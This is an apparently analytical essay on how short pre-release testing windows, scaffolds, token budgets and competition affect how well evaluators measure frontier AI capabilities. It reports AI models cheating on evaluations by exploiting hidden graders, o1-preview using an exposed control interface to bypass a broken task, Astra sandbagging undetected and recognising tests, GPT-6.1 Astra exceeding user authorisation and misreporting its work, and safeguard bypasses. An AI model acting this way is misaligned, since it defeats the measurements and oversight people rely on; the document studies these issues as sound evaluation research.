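| Opus 4.6, MCP-Atlas (tool use) | Effort setting from high to maximum | 62.7% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | From a general harness to OpenAI's own | 57.5% | 64.7% |
| Opus 4.6, an internal AI research test | From the standard to an experimental scaffold | – | More than double |

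The Terminal-Bench rows show diminishing returns. At low effort the model wrote 60% as many tokens as at maximum effort, and at medium effort 77%. Moving from low to medium effort raised the score by 6.0 points, while moving from medium to maximum added more tokens but raised it by only 4.3 points. On MCP-Atlas, maximum effort lowered the score. An evaluator who tested only at maximum effort would have underestimated the model on that benchmark, and would have had to try several settings to notice.

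The better prompt hardly mattered, perhaps because the model was already solving four-fifths of the tasks. The experimental scaffold made by far the largest difference, and Anthropic considered that result in a safety decision about whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but said the doubled score supported the possibility that a model with a very effective scaffold might come close. One test with one scaffold is weak evidence about scaffolds in general. Converting the gain into testing days would also require knowing how long the scaffold took to build.

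Fine-tuning has the least evidence of the elicitation methods considered here. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a model released in early 2025, noted that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. The GPT-4o result shows that fine-tuning can reveal an ability, but not how much it would raise a current model's score or how many days it would take.

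### How the shortfall might shrink with time

None of these experiments measures the shortfall against days of work, so an example has to invent the rate. Suppose that an evaluation without any elicitation would measure half of a model's real time horizon. The shortfall is then one doubling. Suppose also that it halves with every 10 working days of elicitation. After t days it is

S(t) = 2^(−t/10) doublings.

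For a model with a real horizon of eight hours, this purely illustrative rule gives:

| Working days | Shortfall in doublings | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 0.81 | 4 hours 33 minutes |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 hours 39 minutes |
| 20 | 0.25 | 6 hours 44 minutes |

An extra day of testing helps most when the testing window is short. Extending the window from 3 days to 10 removes 0.31 doublings, or about 0.044 per extra day, while extending it from 10 to 20 removes 0.25, or 0.025 per day. On these numbers, a regulator with a fixed number of extra days to distribute should give them first to the evaluators with the shortest windows.

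Short testing windows look worse once set-up time is counted, because set-up takes up a larger share of them. If connecting the model and fixing bugs takes the first two days, a three-day window has one day left for elicitation and ends with a shortfall of 0.93. A 20-day window has 18 days left and ends with a shortfall of 0.29.

The example also assumes that everyone agrees on the model's full ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there is always another way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no clear end. If evaluators use what an attacker could achieve as the endpoint, the shortfall depends on the attacker as well as the model. The same test may fall slightly short of what an amateur could get from the model in a weekend and far short of what a state laboratory could get in a year.

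Real gains may also come in steps. A scaffold adds nothing to the score until it is finished, when it may add a lot at once. Repairing one broken tool can turn dozens of failures into successes in an afternoon. Larger token budgets can also produce sudden gains. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model the institute tested could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who raised the budget from 5 to 20 million and saw no model finish might have wrongly concluded that more tokens would not help.

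Suppose nothing improves the eight-hour model's score until day 12, when the evaluators finish a scaffold that cuts the shortfall from 1 doubling to 0.4. Windows of 3 and 10 days both leave the full shortfall, and a 20-day window leaves 0.4. Extending the window from 3 days to 10, the best use of time on the smooth curve, now achieves nothing. If the important step is instead a bug fix on day 2, almost any window is long enough. How well a rule about the number of testing days works therefore depends on how well the people setting it know which work produces the gains.

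### Whether automation can replace the missing days

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the Financial Times report, explains the company's reply that automation had saved testing time. OpenAI had built a growing set of automated tests because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Experts would still carry out "deep dives" to make sure the tests measured the right things.

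This is a good reply for tests that already exist. A developer that updates a model every few weeks can repeat the same thousand tasks for each update and quickly see whether anything has changed. Software can do much of the grading and can also control how long tests run. UK AISI's published tool optstop keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable enough. This leaves more of a short testing window for other work.

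Designing a new test is slower. UK AISI describes a five-step process for building even its question-and-answer tests, the simplest kind. Computers can do most of the grading, but somebody has to write difficult, clear questions that bear on a real danger. Software for reviewing transcripts also takes several steps to build, and NIST describes evaluators repeatedly adjusting and validating the part that searches for problems. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main kinds of misuse evaluation: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and trials of how much a model helps people with a task. Human work is central to the last two.

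OpenAI could answer that evaluators can do most of this design before the new model arrives, by writing questions and building scaffolds with older models, and then use the short window only to run them. This is probably the best defence of short windows, and UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 show that it can work. But evaluators can't prepare for a difficulty that appears only when they test the new model, as Apollo's experience shows, and a scaffold tuned to an older model may suit the new one badly. OpenAI allows for this in its framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, quotes the framework as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, and notes that OpenAI plans deep dives less often than automated tests. If none takes place between two releases, nobody has checked whether the automated tests still suit the newer model.

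AI agents might speed up the design work too. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes an early example, in which staff working under time pressure used the model to debug the software for its own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems. Such repairs take up the first days of a short testing window, so agents could save considerable time. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could tamper with its own test, and that hurried teams might accept code they did not fully understand. It judged the risk small for Opus 4.6.

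In the second, agents chose what to investigate. Anthropic started 20 of them in parallel to look for misbehaviour, collected their findings, asked a model to propose 20 new directions, and started another 20 agents. It repeated this about fifty times, for a total of roughly 1,000 investigations. Among other things, the agents found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for instructions to make controlled drugs, but sometimes complied when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. Each round built on the one before, so the additional rounds did more than repeat a known test.

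Both examples are promising, but neither measures how much an agent can raise a capability score in a given number of days. The second search also looked for bad behaviour, which is easier to recognise from a single transcript than a missing ability. A suitable experiment would give human evaluators and AI agents the same model, the same practice tasks and five days to improve the scaffold, and compare their scores on tasks that neither group had seen.

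Somebody also has to check the agents' work. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* objects that most of what Anthropic reported was "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. METR's experience with agents in the Hugging Face investigation supports this concern. If a person needs 15 minutes to check one investigation, checking 1,000 takes 250 hours, or more than six working weeks for one reviewer. A team with a one-week window would have to check a sample and trust the agents for the rest.

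## Why a larger capability jump is harder to measure in the same time

Suppose a team spends five working days testing each of two new models, one slightly better than its predecessor and the other far better. The team may measure the second model less accurately because the tests are too easy, the scaffold doesn't suit the model, the token budget cuts off the longest tasks, or the model cheats. But the second model could also be easier to test, since it may need less help to show what it can do.

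### Tests that run out of hard tasks

To find a model's time horizon, evaluators need tasks that are hard enough for it to fail about half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its published estimates, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long, so the estimate for a model this capable depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success rate.

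Suppose a set of tests cannot measure any horizon above 16 hours. A model with a real horizon of 32 hours then has a shortfall of one doubling, and one with a real horizon of 64 hours has a shortfall of two. Each further doubling of the real horizon adds one doubling to the shortfall, even if the elicitation is perfect.

A ceiling on the tasks is a different problem from poor elicitation. A better scaffold can't raise a score above the most the tasks can measure, and extra days with the model help only if evaluators use them to write harder tasks, which they could have done before they had access to the model. A ceiling is also easier to notice. If a model solves almost everything, evaluators know that their tests were too easy, whereas a model that fails because of a bad scaffold can look like a weak model. METR's "at least" means that the real figure may be much higher.

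UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a similar ceiling in tests of hacking. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with that budget, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI therefore elicits the models less fully to get a measurable result, keeping the small budget and a simple scaffold, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

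Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on both hard and easy tasks. On FrontierCyber, where models attack real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. On an easier set of simulated network attacks, Astra's success rate was 100% and Sol's was 94%. No model could have beaten Sol by more than six points on the easier set, so that result alone would make Astra look like a small advance. Small differences can also occur on tests with plenty of room for improvement. On tasks about evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

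Harder tasks take time to build. To time a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay each expert for a working week. Cheaper methods, such as training AI judges to estimate a task's length, may help. A contributor to the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* thought METR might be able to tell whether the next year's models gave a tenfold uplift, but not whether their time horizon exceeded 200 hours.

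### New kinds of model and old scaffolds

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), METR received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview itself eight days later. When METR tested o1-preview with its ordinary methods, in a basic scaffold, the model did worse than those already available to the public. It struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, but it seemed better than the public models at planning and at writing code in a single step.

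METR then adapted the scaffold, for instance by having the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so they were not just a general improvement to the scaffold. If METR had stopped at the basic version, it would have recorded o1-preview as less capable than earlier models.

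Even after this work, METR "could not confidently upper-bound" the capabilities of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. The models reasoned and planned well, and a little work on the scaffold had already produced large gains. METR thought only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits, and it expected better results from fine-tuning or more compute.

This worried some readers at the time, because evaluations are supposed to detect when a model crosses a danger threshold, and evaluators who need weeks to learn how to test a new kind of model may detect it too late. The problem is serious for outside testers, who see the model last. The developer's staff have worked with it for longer and can share what they have learned. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the company's own scaffold, which should have saved some of the learning time.

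The problem with o1-preview also came from its novelty, which is different from the size of its advance. METR built a scaffold called Triframe for o1-preview and later used it for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR tested most models in a standard scaffold but modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. Once evaluators have learned to test a new kind of model, they can reuse much of that work on its successors, even if a successor makes a large jump by doing the same things better. Novelty therefore makes the shortfall larger for larger jumps only if those jumps tend to come from new kinds of model. That is plausible, but o1-preview is only one example.

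### Token budgets and stronger models

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the compute an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task needs millions of tokens, and a week's work needs billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This removes the successes that would have distinguished a much stronger model from an older one, which loses little because it would have failed most of those tasks anyway.

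AISI's measurements of hacking ability fit this explanation. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifts the 80% time horizon of the most capable models from about two hours to about 14 hours. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, models released in November 2025 kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. Over the year of releases AISI examined, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

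The trend gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Each time the horizon measured at the small budget doubles, the horizon measured at the large budget rises by 1.6 doublings. If the large budget counts as thorough elicitation, the small-budget test misses 0.6 of those 1.6 doublings, so its shortfall grows by about 0.38 doublings for every doubling of real capability.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by raising the token budget, and AISI now tests models at several budgets. Its runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60, although a full evaluation needs several attempts at each of many tasks. Calendar time may be harder to reduce, because the steps of one long attempt have to happen in order.

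Evidence from other fields is more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual token budget with a much larger one on five benchmarks. The gains below are averages across six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, a medical test with its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
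| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, so there was less to gain from increasing them. On HealthBench, even a budget hundreds of times larger barely helped. The difference between model generations was clearest on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early while later ones generally continued to improve. But McFadyen and colleagues used only twelve FrontierMath problems, so the results on one or two of them could change this pattern.

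Recent measurements support the idea that stronger models gain more from large token budgets, mainly in hacking and perhaps in mathematics. The evidence is weaker in software engineering, where Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon barely changed when METR gave it 32 million tokens instead of 8 million in one scaffold.

These studies also compare older models with newer ones rather than small jumps with large ones. Suppose five successive models each improve by one doubling and the evaluators never raise the budget. The shortfall grows with every release even though the jumps are all the same size, so the size of a jump doesn't predict it. The link is clearer for two possible successors to the same model, where the one that advances further also has a larger shortfall under the fixed budget.

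### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol when it evaluated the model in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. The model was hard to measure because it cheated. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code showing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

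Wide confidence intervals add to the uncertainty about how to count those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable but probably gives too low a figure, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the runs where the model cheated left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this strong. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

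Stronger models may cheat more, because finding an exploit takes skill. OpenAI observed in its system card for o1-preview that better reasoning contributed to more cheating. In one hacking test, a bug had kept the target computer from starting, and a weaker model would probably have failed. Instead, o1-preview scanned the network, found a control interface that OpenAI had left accessible by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer.

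But cheating also depends on a model's training, the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the task, so a developer could make a model both more capable and more honest. GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor example of cheating caused by a large jump, because METR thought, based on other evidence, that its software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

If evaluators catch a model cheating and count it as failure, they may underestimate the model, but if they miss the cheating, they will overestimate it. Checking for cheating and repeating runs also take time that evaluators could have spent improving the scaffold. Models can also distort a measurement by recognising that they are being tested or by underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when pushed to evade its monitors.

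### Whether stronger models are easier to elicit

A weak model may need carefully worded prompts, examples of the right format and a scaffold that catches its mistakes, while a stronger model can often follow plain instructions, detect when something has gone wrong and try another approach. If this is generally true, the amount by which a simple test set-up underestimates a model's capability could shrink as models become more capable.

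METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) offers some of the best evidence for this. Claude Code and Codex are the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, and many people expected them to outperform METR's general scaffolds. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Before each step in Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

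METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It then resampled the results many times to see how often the specialised scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR's earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not found major improvements either. By contrast, o1-preview went from below the best public models to level with them after modest changes to its scaffold.

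The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker evidence about simple scaffolds, because Triframe is more complicated than Codex in some ways. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so evaluators still need to try more than one scaffold. Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might moderately improve both scaffolds.

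McFadyen and colleagues found another sign that newer models need less help. They compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to benefit less from splitting the budget. The rank correlation between that benefit and release date ranged from -0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to -0.73 on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short attempts. Newer models also tended to gain less from resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because they got more tasks right the first time. These correlations are rough because they are based on only six models.

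In the same experiments, newer models reached higher scores at large budgets. An evaluator testing a much stronger model may therefore need fewer retries and less prompting skill, but longer runs and harder tasks. Specialised scaffolds can still matter. Anthropic found that an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's score on an internal research test.

These studies don't show which effect is larger for a typical release. To test this directly, one team could spend five days with each of several successive models, including at least one that made a large jump, and then several months with the same models and a fresh set of harder tasks. If the extra months raised scores most for the models that made the largest jumps, then short testing would underestimate larger jumps by more, even when every model got the same testing time.

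## What shortens and what lengthens testing when a model is a large advance

A large advance gives a developer reasons both to shorten and to lengthen testing before release. The model is valuable, so each week of delay costs the developer more, but it may also be dangerous, which is a reason to test for longer. If developers usually put the commercial reason first, the models that are hardest to measure also get the least testing time.

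### What four weeks of waiting costs

Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest ECI score at any time. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and a leading model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks (the median). Four extra weeks of testing would use up 57% of a seven-week lead if rivals kept to their own release dates. The six longest leads would have suffered less:

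| Model | Days in the lead | Share taken by four weeks | Overtaken by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 352 | 8% | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 | 98 | 29% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
| o1-mini | 96 | 29% | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 33% | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 46% | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro | 58 | 48% | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

These figures overstate the pressure from rivals in two ways. Epoch counts models, not companies, and three of these six leads ended when one OpenAI model overtook another. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of lead. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score, and few customers would have switched because of it.

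The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is another measure of how long an advantage lasts. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, so four weeks is about a quarter of the lag.

A lead can also be much shorter than the median. By Epoch's scores, Gemini 3 Pro was about three points ahead of GPT-5 Pro when Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 23 days later, and it scored 0.3 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. If Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 3 Pro for another four weeks, the model would never have led. A developer seldom knows its rivals' release dates, so it has to allow for this possibility with every release.

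It is less clear that the pressure grows with the size of the jump. Suppose that a lead earns money in proportion to its size, and that rivals close the gap at 14 points a year, which is how fast Epoch AI finds the frontier has advanced since September 2024. If a model starts G points ahead, rivals gain r points a week, and the developer waits d weeks, then

value lost = Gd − rd²/2, out of a total of G²/2r.

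One unit of value here is a lead of one point for one week. With r = 0.27 and a wait of four weeks, a small and a large lead compare as follows:

| Initial lead | Total value | Value lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7.4 | 5.8 | 79% |
| 6 points | 66.9 | 21.8 | 33% |

Waiting costs the developer of the six-point model nearly four times as much, but leaves it with two-thirds of its advantage. A manager who counts lost sales would feel more pressure to release the larger advance quickly, while one who worries that the lead will disappear during testing would feel less. Real leads don't shrink this smoothly, as Gemini 3 Pro shows. Still, competition alone doesn't guarantee that the largest jumps get the shortest tests.

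### When a test result can delay the release

Testing time is easiest to cut when nothing outside the company requires it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Mint in 2024 that without "hard constraints" it is "easy to do motivated reasoning" and decide that staying in the race requires slightly shorter tests. Even people who care about safety can do this, since each cut can be small and have a respectable reason, such as a test that found nothing last time.

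The same article gives an example of how a large advance could strengthen the temptation. In October 2024, Anthropic was testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see whether it was close to AI Safety Level 3, the company's category for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Some of the safeguards for that level weren't ready, so Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said a model with that rating would have to wait. The rule is sensible, but it means that more elicitation could delay the release and could hardly speed it up. The further a model has advanced, the more likely elicitation is to show that it has reached Level 3.

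Logan Graham, who led the tests, said he had never felt a conflict between the company's finances and its safety promises. That is weak evidence, because people usually don't notice their own motivated reasoning. Anthropic held back its first model for more safety testing before releasing it in early 2023, which is better evidence because the company gave something up by waiting.

Developers can also write exceptions into their limits. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called this a race to the bottom. The clause is more useful to a developer that is catching up than to one that is far ahead. A company whose model is well beyond everyone else's has little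 excuse to test less under this clause, because no other developer has released a comparable model.

### Fast development as a common cause

Fast development could cause both large jumps and short testing windows, even if no developer ever shortened a test because of a jump. Suppose a company finds a better way to train models, so each new model improves more than the last one did. If the company also plans more releases, it has less time for testing between them.

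For example, in a hypothetical slow year, models advance by 2 to 4 points and every tester gets three weeks, while in a hypothetical fast year, they advance by 5 to 7 points and every tester gets one week. Within each year, testing time doesn't depend on the size of the jump. But in the combined data, the larger jumps all have less testing time, so it looks as though developers rush their most impressive models.

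Development has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that progress on METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. These changes roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The new training methods are a plausible cause of both accelerations.

However, faster progress makes jumps larger only if releases don't become more frequent at the same rate. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about 1.9 points in seven weeks. A company that doubles its rate of progress and halves the time between releases has jumps of the same size and half as much time to test each one. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* concludes from Epoch's data that recent changes of lead have been faster but smaller than when GPT-4 and the first reasoning models took the lead. If so, fast development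 could lead to short testing periods and small jumps, the opposite of the pattern in the invented example.

The explanation still matters for choosing a remedy. If a crowded calendar shortens the tests, a rule that adds time only for exceptional models would leave the calendar just as crowded. Comparing models that came out in the same few months would help separate the two explanations, because the general pace of development would be about the same for all of them.

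### Whether delays bought more elicitation

Developers have delayed or restricted several alarming models, but among the recent cases, only the delay of GPT-6 Astra clearly led to more elicitation. These decisions are therefore limited evidence that large jumps get more testing.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra might reach its safety framework's Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier lab had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

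OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several additional measurements, including a new version of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra had scored 100% on the original, but OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of those flaws. It therefore built the new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The new version's name gives its period as June to August 2026, so OpenAI probably finished it around the time of the warning or later. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

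Experts also tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer once someone opened an HTML file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI could then replace "might be Critical" with a definite finding. Evaluators drop work like building a new test and bringing in experts when time is short, so this part of the delay helped measurement.

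Much of the rest went into safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that attack, so the size of its advance doesn't account for everything that slowed the company down that summer.

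The delay did little for outside testers. Almost four weeks passed between the warning and the release, but Apollo still had only three days with Astra and SecureBio six, so treating the four weeks as independent testing time would greatly overestimate it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the launch irresponsible because Astra often recognised that it was being tested, which weakens the evidence of its good behaviour. A longer delay would have met that objection only if evaluators had used it to develop tests that Astra couldn't recognise.

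One of the changes is an alignment evaluation that must take place before staff can use Astra or similar models internally, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Ordinary pre-release testing delays sales but lets the developer's own researchers use the new model in the meantime. A test before internal use delays the researchers too, so there may be more pressure to keep it short.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case. The US government had asked for its 13-day limited preview, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company also thought a phased release suited the model's "step change in capabilities" and the uncertainty about how people might combine it with other tools. The Next Web (2026) described the preview as the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list, with officials approving customers one by one. OpenAI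 complied but objected to making this the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI used the preview mainly to study whether its safeguards stopped misuse without blocking ordinary work, while outside experts kept trying to break them. Before the preview, it had already spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks against those safeguards. The government may have had a different aim, since TechSpot (2026) relayed a report that officials hoped American intelligence agencies could identify threats before hostile users got the model. That could have involved a good deal of elicitation, but the amount is unknown without published results.

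Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the partners used the model to find and fix software bugs ahead of a public release. This defensive work is also a kind of elicitation, done on real software by skilled staff with a strong motive to get results. Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted METR's hardest tasks, so the bugs the partners found may be more informative than more runs on those tasks. But the partners look for bugs in their own products and don't try to establish the most the model can do, so their results set only a lower limit on its capability.

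Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model by imposing export controls, after learning that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time.

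In response, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, so it concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos 5. Most of the work described in the post, however, went into a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The suspension made the model harder to misuse, but the public learned little about the upper limit of its abilities.

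The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra had even less to do with elicitation. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but decided against it in September. In internal tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It had also become less "lazy", giving up less often on hard tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds.

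Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the decline and refine the underlying model. The extra time would therefore go into changing the model. Evaluators could reuse their tests but would have to measure the improved version's abilities again.

GPT-4 remains the best example of a large jump followed by long testing, which lasted about six months. It is hard to know whether alarm at the size of the jump or weak competition lengthened the testing, because the case fits both explanations equally well. OpenAI's nearest rivals took almost another year to catch up, so OpenAI could wait without losing its lead, although it may not have known this at the time.

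### Reserving full tests for large advances

Some developers explicitly tie testing to the size of the capability jump through tiered testing, in which a minor update gets a quick check and a notably more capable model gets a full assessment. If developers follow this rule, larger jumps get longer or deeper tests. Tiering also leaves evaluators more time for models that might be dangerous, because they don't have to repeat weeks of expert work for every small update.

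Anthropic made a promise of this kind when it restored Fable 5. It said it would give government partners expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said its technical staff would work alongside the government's evaluators. Anthropic didn't specify a number of days or how large an advance must be, so it has considerable freedom in applying the promise.

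The lowest tier of testing can be very light. Goldman and Kahn noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Epoch's scores partly support that claim. GPT-4.1 scored about 5 points below o1, which had been out for months, but about 8 points above the most recent version of GPT-4o, a large advance over an earlier model in the same series.

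The frontier is usually the better baseline for judging whether a model creates a new danger. If a stronger model is already available and evaluators have tested it thoroughly, a weaker one adds little new danger. This reasoning fails when the weaker model is better at something specific. GPT-4.1, for example, was optimised for programming, and an overall score could hide an advance in a specialised skill.

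People can also disagree about whether a model is a large advance. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol a step change, while METR thought its software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. Both could be right, since OpenAI was especially interested in the model's hacking ability and METR in its ability to do AI research. A tiered rule has to specify the skill as well as the baseline, or a developer can choose the comparison that gives the result it wants.

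Any such rule is also circular, because evaluators have to measure a jump before it can trigger more testing, and their first measurement comes from the quick check. Suppose a full assessment begins when the measured jump reaches 8 points, and the quick check misses 30% of any jump. A model that has advanced by 10 points then appears to have advanced by 7, so it gets no further testing. The real jump would have to be at least about 11.4 points to trigger the full assessment.

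A tiering rule could underestimate a new kind of model by a wider margin. Under a rule based on METR's first result for o1-preview, in the basic scaffold, the model would have counted as no advance and fallen into the lowest tier, even though its abilities most needed further elicitation.

Developers could avoid this by using a trigger they know before any testing, such as the amount of computation used in training. But more computation doesn't always mean more capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training computation as GPT-5 and still scored about 3 points lower. Comparing two models from the same company would be fairer, because their methods differ less. Even then, a rule based on computation alone could miss an advance that came from a better training method.

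OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests a better trigger. The company investigated further because the model might be Critical, without waiting for proof that it was. In the example above, this would mean estimating how large the jump could be if the quick check had missed as much as it plausibly might. The measured 7 points could represent a real jump of 10, so the model would get the full assessment.

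Such a rule sends more models to full testing when the quick check is poor, which gives developers a reason to improve the check. The rule still relies on an honest estimate of what the check might have missed. A developer in a hurry could assume that its quick check misses only 10%, which would raise the measured 7 points to 7.8 and keep the model just below the trigger.

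## Whether the public record shows the largest jumps getting the least testing

If larger jumps get less testing, the models with the largest ECI gains should have the shortest testing windows. Developers and evaluators have published enough figures to check this for about a dozen models. This check covers only testing time, not how much capability the evaluators missed. The closest public evidence on whether they miss more when the jump is larger is METR's later re-measurements of several models.

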